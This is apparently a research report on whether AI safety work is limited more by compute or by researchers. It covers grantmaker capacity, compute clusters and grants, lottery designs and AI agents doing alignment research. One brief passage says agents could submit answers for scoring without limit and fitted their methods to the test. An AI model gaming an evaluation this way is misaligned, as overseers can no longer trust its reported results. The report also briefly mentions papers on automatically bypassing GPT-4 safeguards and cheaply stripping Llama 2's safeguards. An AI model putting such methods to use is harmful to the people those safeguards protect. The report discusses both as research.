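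The projects that Kairos and Constellation suggested for their residents included a shared fund to cover the compute needs of independent safety researchers. The resident would find out how much compute these researchers need, work out whether they need a cluster, and give out a first round of grants. Independent researchers can go without GPUs that donors would happily pay for because nobody has the time to run such a fund.

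### Good projects

Peter Favaloro, a technical AI safety grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), described a shortage of good projects. His team had tried to find out which opportunities it was missing, and he wrote that it was "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready [technical AI safety] grants we've found". "Shovel-ready" projects can start as soon as the money arrives.

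This is good evidence about what a large funder could see at the time, but the standard is high, because an excellent project can still need a lead researcher, a clearer plan or a bigger team before it can start. In the same comment, Favaloro said that a lack of grantmaking capacity had held back the funder's technical grants for a year or two, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. The team was therefore short of people to look for good projects when it reported that there were few.

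A more recent funding round in Britain found a fair number of projects worth funding. The Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The money, £27 million in total from several partners, can pay for compute as well as people. The institute rejected more than nine in ten applications, which could suggest that good projects are scarce, but some of the 41 shortlisted projects it turned down may have missed out because money was limited.

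Grantmakers can also create projects. Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving gives an example in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025). Jason Gross, a researcher, asked for $10,000 of compute for one experiment. Mendel encouraged Gross to think bigger, and after several conversations gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They later founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematically proving that software does what it should.

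According to Mendel, the technical safety team tripled its staff in a year, while its grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million. The team believes that its impact per dollar stayed about the same. If the number of good projects had been fixed, the extra money would probably have gone to worse ones. This is only weak evidence, because the team was judging its own grants and had made many of them very recently. But it suggests that some of the apparent shortage of projects was a shortage of people to find and develop them.

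### Grantmakers

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world work full time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. Hazell's experience over two and a half years at Coefficient Giving is more useful evidence. The AI governance team there regularly rejected proposals that were plausibly good enough, or left them waiting, because it didn't have the staff to evaluate them.

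In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, made the same case more strongly in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026). He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that if Coefficient Giving hired one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. Its hiring rounds often ended with fewer hires than planned, and it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

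Scott Alexander, a blogger who has made grants part-time for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that the money had to go unspent. In the comments, he named five organisations, including Apollo Research, METR and MATS, that could each use an extra $10 million well by Coefficient Giving's own standards. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who spend a month or two looking into groups like these and then direct millions of dollars to them. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if that works.

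Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good one might still be short of money:

- It may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and money from other funders is scarcer.
- It may be able to use more money well, but not as well as the other things Coefficient Giving could fund.
- It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient Giving can't reassess every grantee every few months.
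- It may be in the queue for a larger grant that nobody has had time to investigate.

Only the last two reasons are about grantmaking capacity. The first is a shortage of money from other funders, and the second is effectively that the extra work isn't good enough. Muehlhauser also said that the new staff would spend most of their time developing strategy and creating new organisations, which takes far more time per dollar than responding to applications.

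Later in 2026, Coefficient Giving said it had shortened its investigations and now required fewer people to approve a typical grant. It also announced more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Neither was on Alexander's list, but the grants support the broader point that established groups can use large sums. They also show that a funder can increase its grantmaking capacity by changing its procedures as well as by hiring.

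Other commenters doubted that the field needed more grantmakers. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that about 1,400 people worked full time on AI safety and that there were 50 grantmakers, or one for every 28 people. If an average organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker would cover about three organisations, which seemed a light load. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the number of people who could do safety work if funded matters more than the number already doing it.

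Aaron Scher's objection is harder to answer. If a funder has plenty of money and few strong applicants, extra grantmakers help only if they can create good projects that would not otherwise exist. Scher thought this was probably very difficult and had not seen enough evidence to be confident that grantmakers could do it. The example of Theorem suggests they can, and Mendel's account of the team's growth is some further evidence, but neither comes from an outside evaluation.

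In June, a rejected applicant for these jobs posted Coefficient Giving's rejection email, which mentioned more than 1,500 applications. The large number of rejections fits the pattern at MATS, though several commenters took it as proof that the shortage was imaginary. Muehlhauser had already explained that Coefficient Giving keeps a high hiring bar partly because managers' time is scarce too. A fairer criticism is that the organisation chooses where to set that bar. If leaving a job empty really delays $30 million of good grants by a year, a somewhat weaker hire might be well worth a manager's time.

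A shortage of grantmakers is a poor argument against buying compute. Increasing the compute budget of a group they already know takes grantmakers far less time than finding a founder and helping to start a new organisation. If grantmakers' time is a funder's main constraint, grants that move a lot of money per hour of work become more attractive, provided the group has experiments worth running.

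### What happens when you ask hiring managers about hiring

None of these interviews and surveys seems to have asked people whether they would rather have another employee or the same amount of money for compute. MATS asked about talent needs and skills gaps, and Barnes's survey asked about hiring. People who hire will naturally talk about the jobs they can't fill. A researcher waiting for GPUs at the same organisation might have named a different problem, although researchers in general also put hiring ahead of compute when asked how they would spend a larger budget.

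The organisations reporting these shortages also tend to run programmes that address them, so the number of organisations reporting a shortage of people is weaker evidence than it looks. MATS and BlueDot train people, Kairos and Constellation were recruiting for their residency, and Coefficient Giving was advertising for grantmakers. These organisations may still be right, since one that sincerely believes generalists are scarce would start a programme for generalists.

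The best reason to believe funders and hiring managers is that their behaviour fits what they say. Employers leave jobs open when they can't find a good enough candidate, and the largest funder says it has money it can't spend fast enough. Both are signs one would expect if people were the binding constraint, and an organisation gives up more by leaving jobs unfilled or money unspent than by answering an interview question. MATS's findings also go partly against its own interests, since it mostly trains new researchers and has no obvious reason to exaggerate how little employers want juniors.

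Compute may also be missing from these complaints because organisations have already paid for it. MATS (2026) gives its autumn fellows a compute budget of $8,000 a month. At the November market price, that would run nearly four H100s continuously, or pay for about four projects a month like Kane and colleagues' fine-tuning study. Fellows with that much compute are unlikely to say it is their main problem. Their experience shows that money can buy enough compute for ordinary experiments, but not whether researchers without such a budget have enough.

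Reported shortages can also change quickly. An older forum post, *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, described a time when grantmakers could fund every project they found promising and still had money left over, so the hard part was turning money into new researchers and projects. Within a month or two, according to the post, money had become the main limit. The post relied mostly on word of mouth, but if it was right, the number of able researchers can hardly have changed so quickly. The change was in how much money funders had relative to the number of good applications. Funders who say today that people are scarce are therefore partly describing how much money they have.

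### Would researchers ask for more compute if they expected to get it?

Funders' own caution could explain why they receive few good proposals that need a lot of compute. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* that funders have been so cautious that most people with very ambitious plans for using compute don't think anyone would consider those plans. They therefore propose something smaller or do something else. Funders, who see only what people propose, may then take the small number of such proposals as evidence that compute isn't what the field lacks.

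Gross's request for $10,000 shows that applicants do sometimes ask for much less than a funder would give. Coefficient Giving presumably agrees to some extent, since it now encourages grantees to plan larger compute budgets. But when Mendel encouraged Gross to think bigger, the result was a new organisation rather than a much larger version of the experiment. At least part of what Gross had lacked was a grantmaker's time and encouragement.

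Applicants who expect a refusal will ask for fewer staff as well as fewer GPUs, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget more for salaries too. Timid applications are therefore a reason to think that total budgets are too small, but they don't show that compute should get a larger share. That would require evidence that applicants cut their compute requests more than their staffing requests. They might, if they see a salary as a normal expense and a large cloud bill as an extravagance, but nobody seems to have checked.

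The argument is also more convincing for expensive projects. Most fine-tuning and interpretability experiments cost at most a few thousand dollars, so applicants have little reason to fear that requesting the money will get their proposal rejected. Someone who wants to pretrain a large model or run AI agents on millions of dollars' worth of compute has much more reason not to ask. Any hidden demand for compute is probably mostly for projects like these.

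When Hobbhahn suggested very large compute grants to funders, one response was that they should first understand in more detail what the money would pay for. This objection again reflects a shortage of good projects. Hobbhahn replied that funders should commit to the grants first, because few people will work out a detailed plan for a grant that doesn't seem to exist. People who could run such a project often have other good options, and Hobbhahn thinks only a serious public commitment would persuade them to try. Apollo could benefit from such grants, since it works on monitoring AI systems, and Hobbhahn expects monitoring to improve a lot with scale.

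Commenters also objected that Coefficient Giving's staff are already short of time, so a new programme of very large grants would take time from other work. A funder could limit the extra work by announcing a single round with a high ceiling on compute and seeing what proposals arrive. Many strong proposals from people who had never applied for so much would support Hobbhahn. If the round attracted mostly vague plans, or requests for compute from groups with nobody free to run the experiments, the funders' original view would look right.

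## What happened when safety researchers were given compute?

Safety researchers who got free compute used it and published a lot of papers. It is unclear how much of that work they would have done anyway, because none of the main programmes compared its users with similar researchers who didn't get free compute. The results show that free compute is useful to groups that already have good people. They are much weaker evidence that it is more useful than spending the same money another way.

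### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The best-documented programme is the Center for AI Safety's. In February 2023 it began lending researchers time on a cluster of 256 A100s, with staff to help them use it. By November, about 200 people working on 63 projects had joined, and the cluster had contributed to 32 papers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023). A year later, *AISN #45* (2024) put the totals at about 350 researchers and 109 papers, with more than 4,000 citations.

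Some of these papers are well known. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page lists one describing an automated method for getting around the safeguards on GPT-4 and other models, and another showing that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. A third describes a lie detector that asks a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie.

The total of 109 overstates what outsiders gained. In its newsletter, the center also describes several of the best-known papers, including the one on getting around safeguards, as its own research. The supported work includes methods for detecting Android malware, which have little to do with AI safety. It also includes a paper showing that a few hundred dollars is enough to remove most of the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2. The trial and error behind that result may have cost much more, but a small cash grant might have covered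 that too.

The center asked users what difference the cluster made. Of the labs that replied, 70% said their project "would not have been possible in its current scope" without it, and the other 30% said it significantly sped up their work. The newsletter doesn't say how many labs replied, and people who depend on a free service have a reason to praise it. The 70% could also include projects that would otherwise have gone ahead with a smaller model or fewer repeat runs. The answers are consistent with published papers, in which a lack of compute more often shrinks an experiment than stops it.

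Many of the users could probably have gotten compute elsewhere. The professors on the center's list work at universities such as Stanford, Berkeley, Cambridge and ETH Zurich. Stanford now has a cluster of 248 H100s, which serves more than 190 research groups. According to Stanford's *Marlowe Enables Next-Gen AI and Data-Driven Discovery at Scale*, a professor who joins starts with 5,000 free GPU-hours, enough for about nine projects like Kane and colleagues' fine-tuning study.

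### Papers per GPU

If the center had divided its cluster's 256 A100s equally among the 63 projects of 2023, each would have had about four, the same number that the typical academic in the 2024 survey could already use. But a shared cluster lets one group use dozens of GPUs for a few days while the others are writing or planning.

The cluster's size also sets a rough upper limit on how much compute each paper used:

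1. From February 2023 to December 2024, 256 GPUs running continuously would have supplied about 4.1 million A100-hours.
2. Divided by 109 papers, that is about 38,000 hours per paper.
3. At the training speeds used earlier, 38,000 A100-hours are worth about 17,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $49,000 at the November 2026 market price.

That is about 30 times as many GPU-hours as Kane and colleagues used. Some of the cluster's papers may have needed unusually large experiments. But the total also includes failed experiments, projects that never led to a paper and hours when GPUs were idle. The newsletters don't report how much of the time the GPUs were in use, so it is impossible to tell how much of the $49,000 went on research.

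Output per GPU also depends on the period measured. The cluster contributed to between three and four papers a month in 2023 and more than six a month in 2024. If the cluster stayed the same size, output per GPU almost doubled, probably because papers take months to write. A funder who judged the cluster after nine months would therefore probably have seriously underrated it.

Papers per user rose from 0.16 to 0.31 over the same period, but this figure depends on how many people work on each paper. Six students who write one paper together look a sixth as productive as one student who writes a paper alone, even if both papers used the same compute and were equally good.

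Even a perfect count would give only an average, while a donor deciding whether to buy another 256 GPUs needs to know what the next 63 projects would produce. Those projects would be worse than the average if the center picked the best applicants first, but they might be just as good if it turned away good applicants more or less at random.

### Why did the cluster close to most outsiders?

The Center for AI Safety later restricted access to its cluster. Its *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* form cited limited capacity and gave priority to professors, with a notice at the top that applications were closed. By September 2025 the center was accepting new outside applicants only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences.

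The only explanation either page gives for the restrictions is limited capacity. The center may have had more good applicants than its GPUs could support, which would suggest unmet demand. It may have lacked the money to expand. Or it may have wanted more of the cluster for its own staff, in which case the restrictions wouldn't be evidence about how much outsiders need compute.

Giving priority to professors probably reduced the cluster's effect. Professors are easier to vet, and their students can benefit too, but independent researchers and students at poorer universities are less likely to have other hardware. To fund work that would not otherwise happen, a programme should look for good researchers who cannot get compute elsewhere. Vetting them takes staff time, so a shortage of grantmaking staff can determine who gets GPUs.

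### The grants to Jacob Steinhardt's lab

In 2022, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $1,443,540 over three years for Hofvarpnir Studios to build and maintain a compute cluster for Jacob Steinhardt's lab at the University of California, Berkeley. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI would also use the cluster. It made a second grant in May 2025, giving the lab $2,587,634 over three years to buy compute (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*, 2025).

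The second grant is worth about $863,000 a year, 80% more than the first. At the November market price, it would pay for about 33 H100s running all year. If a lab of 20 people shared them, an assumed number, each person would have about 1.7 H100s, roughly equivalent to a typical academic's four A100s.

The renewal is better evidence than the survey of cluster users. Open Philanthropy had three years to see what the lab did with its first cluster, and in 2025 it chose to spend considerably more. Although it often complains of a shortage of people, it evidently thought compute was worth buying for a lab that already had an experienced leader and a supply of graduate students. One would expect this if compute and people are complements.

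Both grants were for compute, so they don't show what Steinhardt would have bought with unrestricted money. The grant pages also don't include how much the lab used the first cluster or what research came from it. Larger experiments had become normal by 2025, so the lab may have needed a bigger budget just to continue the same kind of work.

Clusters also need people to run them. Open Philanthropy recommended a separate grant of $1,126,160 for a cluster at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, to cover a part-time system administrator as well as the machines. Renting from a cloud provider avoids some of this work, which is one reason to give researchers a compute budget instead of hardware.

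### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals

Open Philanthropy treated compute as an ordinary research cost in its 2025 *Request for Proposals*. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research in 21 areas, and more if it received enough good applications. Applicants could request only research expenses, such as cloud compute or access to hosted models, or funding for a whole project, including salaries. They first submitted a 300-word outline. Open Philanthropy expected to decide faster on some of the expenses-only requests, and it encouraged graduate students to apply if they needed more compute for an ambitious project.

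The call was partly an experiment to measure demand for funding. It could have been a good test of the claim that compute is the main limit, since the same funder was offering money for both chips and people. If many strong applicants had wanted only compute, that would have been evidence that they already had the people they needed.

Such a result would still need careful interpretation, because what applicants request depends partly on their jobs. A professor whose university pays the lab's salaries may request only compute, while an independent researcher with no income will request a salary even if GPUs are also scarce. It would be fairer to compare applicants in similar jobs and to look at what they cut when Open Philanthropy offered less than they requested.

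The information Coefficient Giving did disclose suggests a shortage of grantmakers. Its late-2025 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), described "substantial interest" from researchers throughout the year. The team had only three grantmakers, who had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals. It wanted more staff partly so that it could reopen the call and keep it open for longer.

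This kind of triage probably disadvantages small compute requests most. The call's grants would typically start at $50,000, enough to buy compute for about 27 projects like Kane and colleagues'. Open Philanthropy was willing to consider smaller requests, but a grantmaker with many applications waiting has little reason to spend an hour on a $2,000 GPU bill when the same hour could go toward allocating a million dollars.

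### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a British programme, also offers compute as part of a larger package. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By the first awards in February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

When the Alignment Project launched, the UK government offered grants of up to £1 million and a pool of up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would also supply compute. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, successful applicants get some mix of cash, compute credits and expert help, suited to their project.

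The AWS credits are worth about $6.7 million. At the November market price, that would rent about 260 H100s for a year, with more than twice the computing power of the Center for AI Safety's cluster. AWS may well charge more than the market price, in which case the credits would buy less. Split equally among the 60 funded projects, they come to about £83,000 each.

Dividing the credits equally would make little sense, because the projects need such different amounts of compute. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could help people control AI systems, and may need hardly any. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli plan to test a more predictable way of training models "at meaningful scale", which could use a lot. The more than 800 applications are therefore evidence of demand for research funding in general. The share of the credits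 that grantees request and then use would be much better evidence of demand for compute.

The first grantees have had less than a year, so it is too early to judge their results. When the results arrive, comparing the 60 winners with the 41 shortlisted applicants who lost would exaggerate the effect of the money. Expert reviewers picked the proposals they thought were best, so the winners would probably have done better even if nobody had received a grant.

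### Why a long queue is weak evidence

General research facilities tend to report the same kinds of figures. The US National AI Research Resource pilot, for example, supported about 900 teams and educators. Sweden's national academic computing organisation, NAISS (2025), reported high demand for its machines and more than 1,430 publications that acknowledged its help in 2024, 10% more than the year before. These figures show that scientists want and use free compute, but not how much the amount of science would change if there were more or less of it.

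People request free resources even for uses worth much less than the resources cost. Suppose a cluster offers 100,000 free GPU-hours, which would cost $2.95 each to rent, and researchers ask for 300,000. The research would be worth $5 an hour for 50,000 of those hours, but only 50 cents an hour for the other 250,000, which might go to extra repeat runs or experiments that nobody has thought through.

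| What the funder does | Cost | Value of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 100,000 hours and cuts every request by two-thirds | $295,000 | $125,000 |
| Buys 100,000 hours and serves the best uses first | $295,000 | $275,000 |
| Buys 50,000 hours and serves the best uses first | $147,500 | $250,000 |

The cluster has three times as many requests as it can meet, but the funder would do best to halve the cluster. Doubling it to shorten the queue would cost another $295,000 and add research worth at most $50,000, unless the funder was bad at picking the best uses. With different numbers, expansion could easily be worthwhile. The length of the queue doesn't show whether it is, especially since researchers who expect their requests to be cut will ask for more than they need.

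A short queue can mislead as well. People don't apply to a programme they have never heard of or believe is closed.

Unused compute is more informative, because people who turn down something free must lack something else, as with the Google chips described earlier.

Funders could learn more about how much researchers need compute by, for example, letting each successful applicant choose between $50,000 of credits and $25,000 in cash. Anyone who takes the cash values the credits at less than half their face value. Choosing the credits means giving up money that could have paid part of a salary, which is a much more convincing sign of need than applying for free GPUs.

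### What a lottery would show

A lottery would measure the effect of compute more directly. A programme with too few credits for all its applicants could reject the weak applications and draw winners at random from the rest. Winners and losers would then be equally talented and keen on average, so any difference in their later work that was too large to be chance would come from the credits. The programme would also have to follow the losers and find out whether they dropped their projects, shrank them or got GPUs elsewhere.

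A third group could receive the same value in cash. If the cash group did as well as the credit group, the researchers needed money, and there would be no reason to restrict how they spent it. If the credit group did clearly better, either compute was hard to buy or the cash group spent its money less productively.

The programme could fund the outstanding proposals outright, reject the poor ones and hold the lottery only among those near the borderline. The result would be closer to the marginal value of compute, because those are the projects that a slightly larger budget would fund.

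The effect of giving researchers compute is hard to measure, mainly because the field is small. Suppose a programme gives compute credits to 50 of 100 applicants, and the credits raise the proportion who complete a good project within two years from 40% to 60%. That would be a very large effect, but a study of this size would fail to detect it nearly half the time. Reliably detecting an increase of 10 percentage points would take almost 800 applicants.

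The Alignment Project received that many applications in total, but shortlisted only 101. Several funders could pool their borderline applicants, or a single programme could repeat the lottery over several rounds. Having experts score the finished work without knowing who got credits would also detect smaller differences than counting completed projects.

A lottery would still miss researchers who never apply, including anyone who gave up on large experiments years ago. Its results would also depend on the size of the grants. Credits worth $5,000 might have a large effect on a student with no other compute, but hardly any on a nonprofit with a $50,000 compute budget. Neither could use them to test whether something happens only in training runs that cost millions.

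## Does automated research make compute the scarcer input?

Automated research makes compute more valuable to outside safety researchers, because they can use it for work they once had to hire people to do. AI agents already do some of this work better than people when a computer can score the result. They do much worse on open-ended research. In one test, agents with thousands of dollars to spend wrote papers that experts rejected, and left more than half of their main budget unspent. For that kind of work, the scarcest input is still people who can choose good questions and recognise wrong answers.

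### How compute buys labour

An agent's labour costs whatever its tokens cost. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put this at about $4 an hour for an agent doing alignment research, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. A funder who can't find another engineer at any salary may therefore be able to buy tokens to do some of an engineer's work.

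*From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes this reasoning furthest. If artificial researchers were as capable as human ones, and effective compute kept growing about tenfold a year, the same money would run about 18 times as many of them after little more than a year. But this covers only the thinking part of research, and they would still have to run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore separates inference compute, which runs the artificial researchers, from experimental compute, which they use to test ideas. A shortage of either can limit how much the other contributes.

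People also still have to do some of the tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that are complements. It distinguishes efficiency, which gets more work out of each chip on tasks AI can already do, from capability, which shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Under those assumptions, efficiency gains help less and less unless AI can also do more of the tasks.

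The invented project from the start of this report shows how this changes what a team should buy. The project takes one researcher-year, at $200,000, and $50,000 of GPU time. Suppose the researcher spends 200 of the year's 2,000 hours choosing and designing the project, 1,400 writing code and running experiments, and 400 checking the results and writing them up. Now suppose agents take over the 1,400 hours of coding and experiments at $4 an hour. In the last column, checking and writing up take 1,000 hours because agents' work is much harder to check.

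| | No agents | Agents, 400 hours of checking | Agents, 1,000 hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's hours per project | 2,000 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Projects per researcher per year | 1 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Cost of experiments per year | $50,000 | $167,000 | $83,000 |
| Cost of agents per year | $0 | $19,000 | $9,000 |
| Compute as a share of spending | 20% | 48% | 32% |

If the team kept its compute budget at $50,000, the researcher would finish no more projects than before, because the GPU time would run out first. Agents can therefore make compute the main constraint for a team that was previously short of people. The effect is much smaller when experiments are cheap. For a project like Kane and colleagues' fine-tuning study, with about $1,900 of GPU time, compute would rise from 1% of spending to 11% in the middle column's scenario, and most of that would pay for the agents.

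### Can extra labour replace experiments?

A team with plenty of agents and few chips could try to make up for the shortage by designing better experiments. Whether this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much buyers switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. If the price of compute halves and salaries stay the same, a lab with an elasticity of 0 keeps the same amount of compute per researcher. With an elasticity of 1, it doubles its compute per researcher, so the split of its spending doesn't change. With an elasticity of 2.58, it buys about six times as much compute per researcher, and its spending on compute triples relative to salaries.

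The two earlier estimates, 2.58 and roughly zero, come from the same data. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and salaries' share of spending fell. Because the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as it got cheaper, compute and labour look like substitutes.

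The second estimate counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than salaries. The labs appear to have spent a growing share of their money on these experiments as they became more expensive. That suggests the labs couldn't replace experiments with labour, so the two look like complements.

Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is right, and the data are too poor to settle it. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. It also conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that most of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute went to experiments. The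 first estimate is fragile too, because it fell from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which narrowly implies complements, when they calculated compute prices differently.

The difference matters a great deal once agents make labour cheap. A more general version of the formula used earlier is

output = (0.3 × C^r + 0.7 × L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity

Here C is compute for experiments and L is research labour, including agents. The 0.3 is the same invented weight as before. Suppose C stays the same while L grows.

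| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 0.5 | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 | 5.0 times | 25 times |
| 2.58 | 6.6 times | 58 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour could not raise output by more than 3.3 times, and after the first tenfold increase in labour, nearly all the remaining gains would have to come from more experiments. With an elasticity of 2.58, extra agents remain useful for much longer.

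Neither estimate applies directly to safety research. Both describe labs trying to improve algorithms, where results are easy to measure, and both assume that AI did none of the research before 2025. But the size of an informative experiment matters in safety research too. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers can learn what they need at a thousandth of the frontier scale, the same chips will run a thousand times as many experiments. Extra agents could therefore do a lot for outsiders who work on small models before chips run out. Theorists may need no experiments, in which case inference compute can replace labour without being limited by the chips available for experiments.

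### Agents on alignment problems with a score

The best results so far come from Anthropic, on problems where the agents could measure their own progress. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents train a strong model using labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

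Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work. The agents cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour including the experiments. At $150 an hour, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800, so the agents were no cheaper in total. But they worked seven times as many hours and didn't have to be recruited.

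The score overstates what the agents achieved. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. One of their best ideas also worked on maths and coding problems, but another failed on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

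Chen and colleagues guarded against some of these problems. Their agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and tried to reduce ten known flaws, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to defeat safeguards. The agents had to raise a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The researchers kept one benchmark for each flaw hidden from the agents and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For each flaw, the best method improved the score on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

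For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven flaws the researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, which suggests that on problems like these they need little guidance once someone has chosen the benchmarks.

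An outside team could afford this kind of search. Running five agents for the full 48 hours at $4 an hour each would cost $960. Training 150 models for half an hour each on an H200 would take 75 GPU-hours, or about $520 at the November market price of $6.88 an hour. The total would be about $1,500, plus the GPU time for scoring the models. A single researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

Experimental compute matters more when each attempt is expensive to test. Chen and colleagues warn that harder flaws may appear only when a model works alone for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. The search for rare misbehaviour described earlier cost $24,000 for one model. Running it on 150 candidate methods would cost $3.6 million, while the agents proposing the methods would still cost about $1,000. Experimental compute would then be by far the scarcest input, although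 a team could save most of the money by testing only the few most promising methods this way.

More compute also wouldn't make every useful experiment possible. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had gone through only part of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 solutions and brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. An outside team would need Anthropic's permission to repeat this, however many GPUs it had.

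### Resolution's bet on theory

The largest outside investment in this approach is Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution in July 2026. Resolution, originally called Sequent, can count on $108 million. The other $52 million depends on both how well it hires and how much compute it needs. These terms suggest that Coefficient Giving sees compute and people as complements, since a funder that thought agents could replace people would have no reason to make money for compute depend partly on hiring.

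Resolution plans to spend its compute budget on tokens for "semiautomated" theory, in which people and AI models work out arguments together, and on GPUs for small and medium experiments. It has ruled out large training runs. It also wants a critical mass of excellent researchers and will pay them well above usual nonprofit and university salaries, though it can't match the equity that frontier labs offer. Its announcement doesn't give the split between salaries and compute, so the grant doesn't show how much a well-funded team would choose to spend on each.

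Resolution's main reason for acting now is that frontier models can finally make real progress on theory. It argues that theorists also have more ways to check whether they are right than researchers who try to raise a score. For example, a proof is either valid or not, and an agent whose proof is invalid can try again. Its other reason is that funding is available. Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant only six weeks after the first conversation, and Resolution expected much more philanthropic money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock market listing.

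The grant is close to what Hobbhahn had asked funders for, and it will help show whether an organisation outside the labs can turn a large compute budget into safety research. It has been running for only a few months, so there are no results yet.

### Agents on open-ended research

Agents do much worse when they have to work out for themselves what a good result would look like. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new training technique. Their results had to match those of a recent technique by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen that technique. They had no internet access and had to do everything themselves, from thinking of ideas to analysing the experiments.

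Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading. Its method also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results after similar training times. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised the human technique but still couldn't fully match it. The agents therefore had trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out.

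This is a test of AI research in general, and it covers only one technique. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the result for that model may also understate what lab staff can do with their own models. If labs sell outsiders a restricted model, outsiders who pay for tokens get less capable labour than the labs have.

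Kirgis and colleagues asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to research the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model is suited to. The agents had six days, $3,000 for tokens and separate GPU credits. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

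Both papers failed clearly, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without human help, including hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. But they gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

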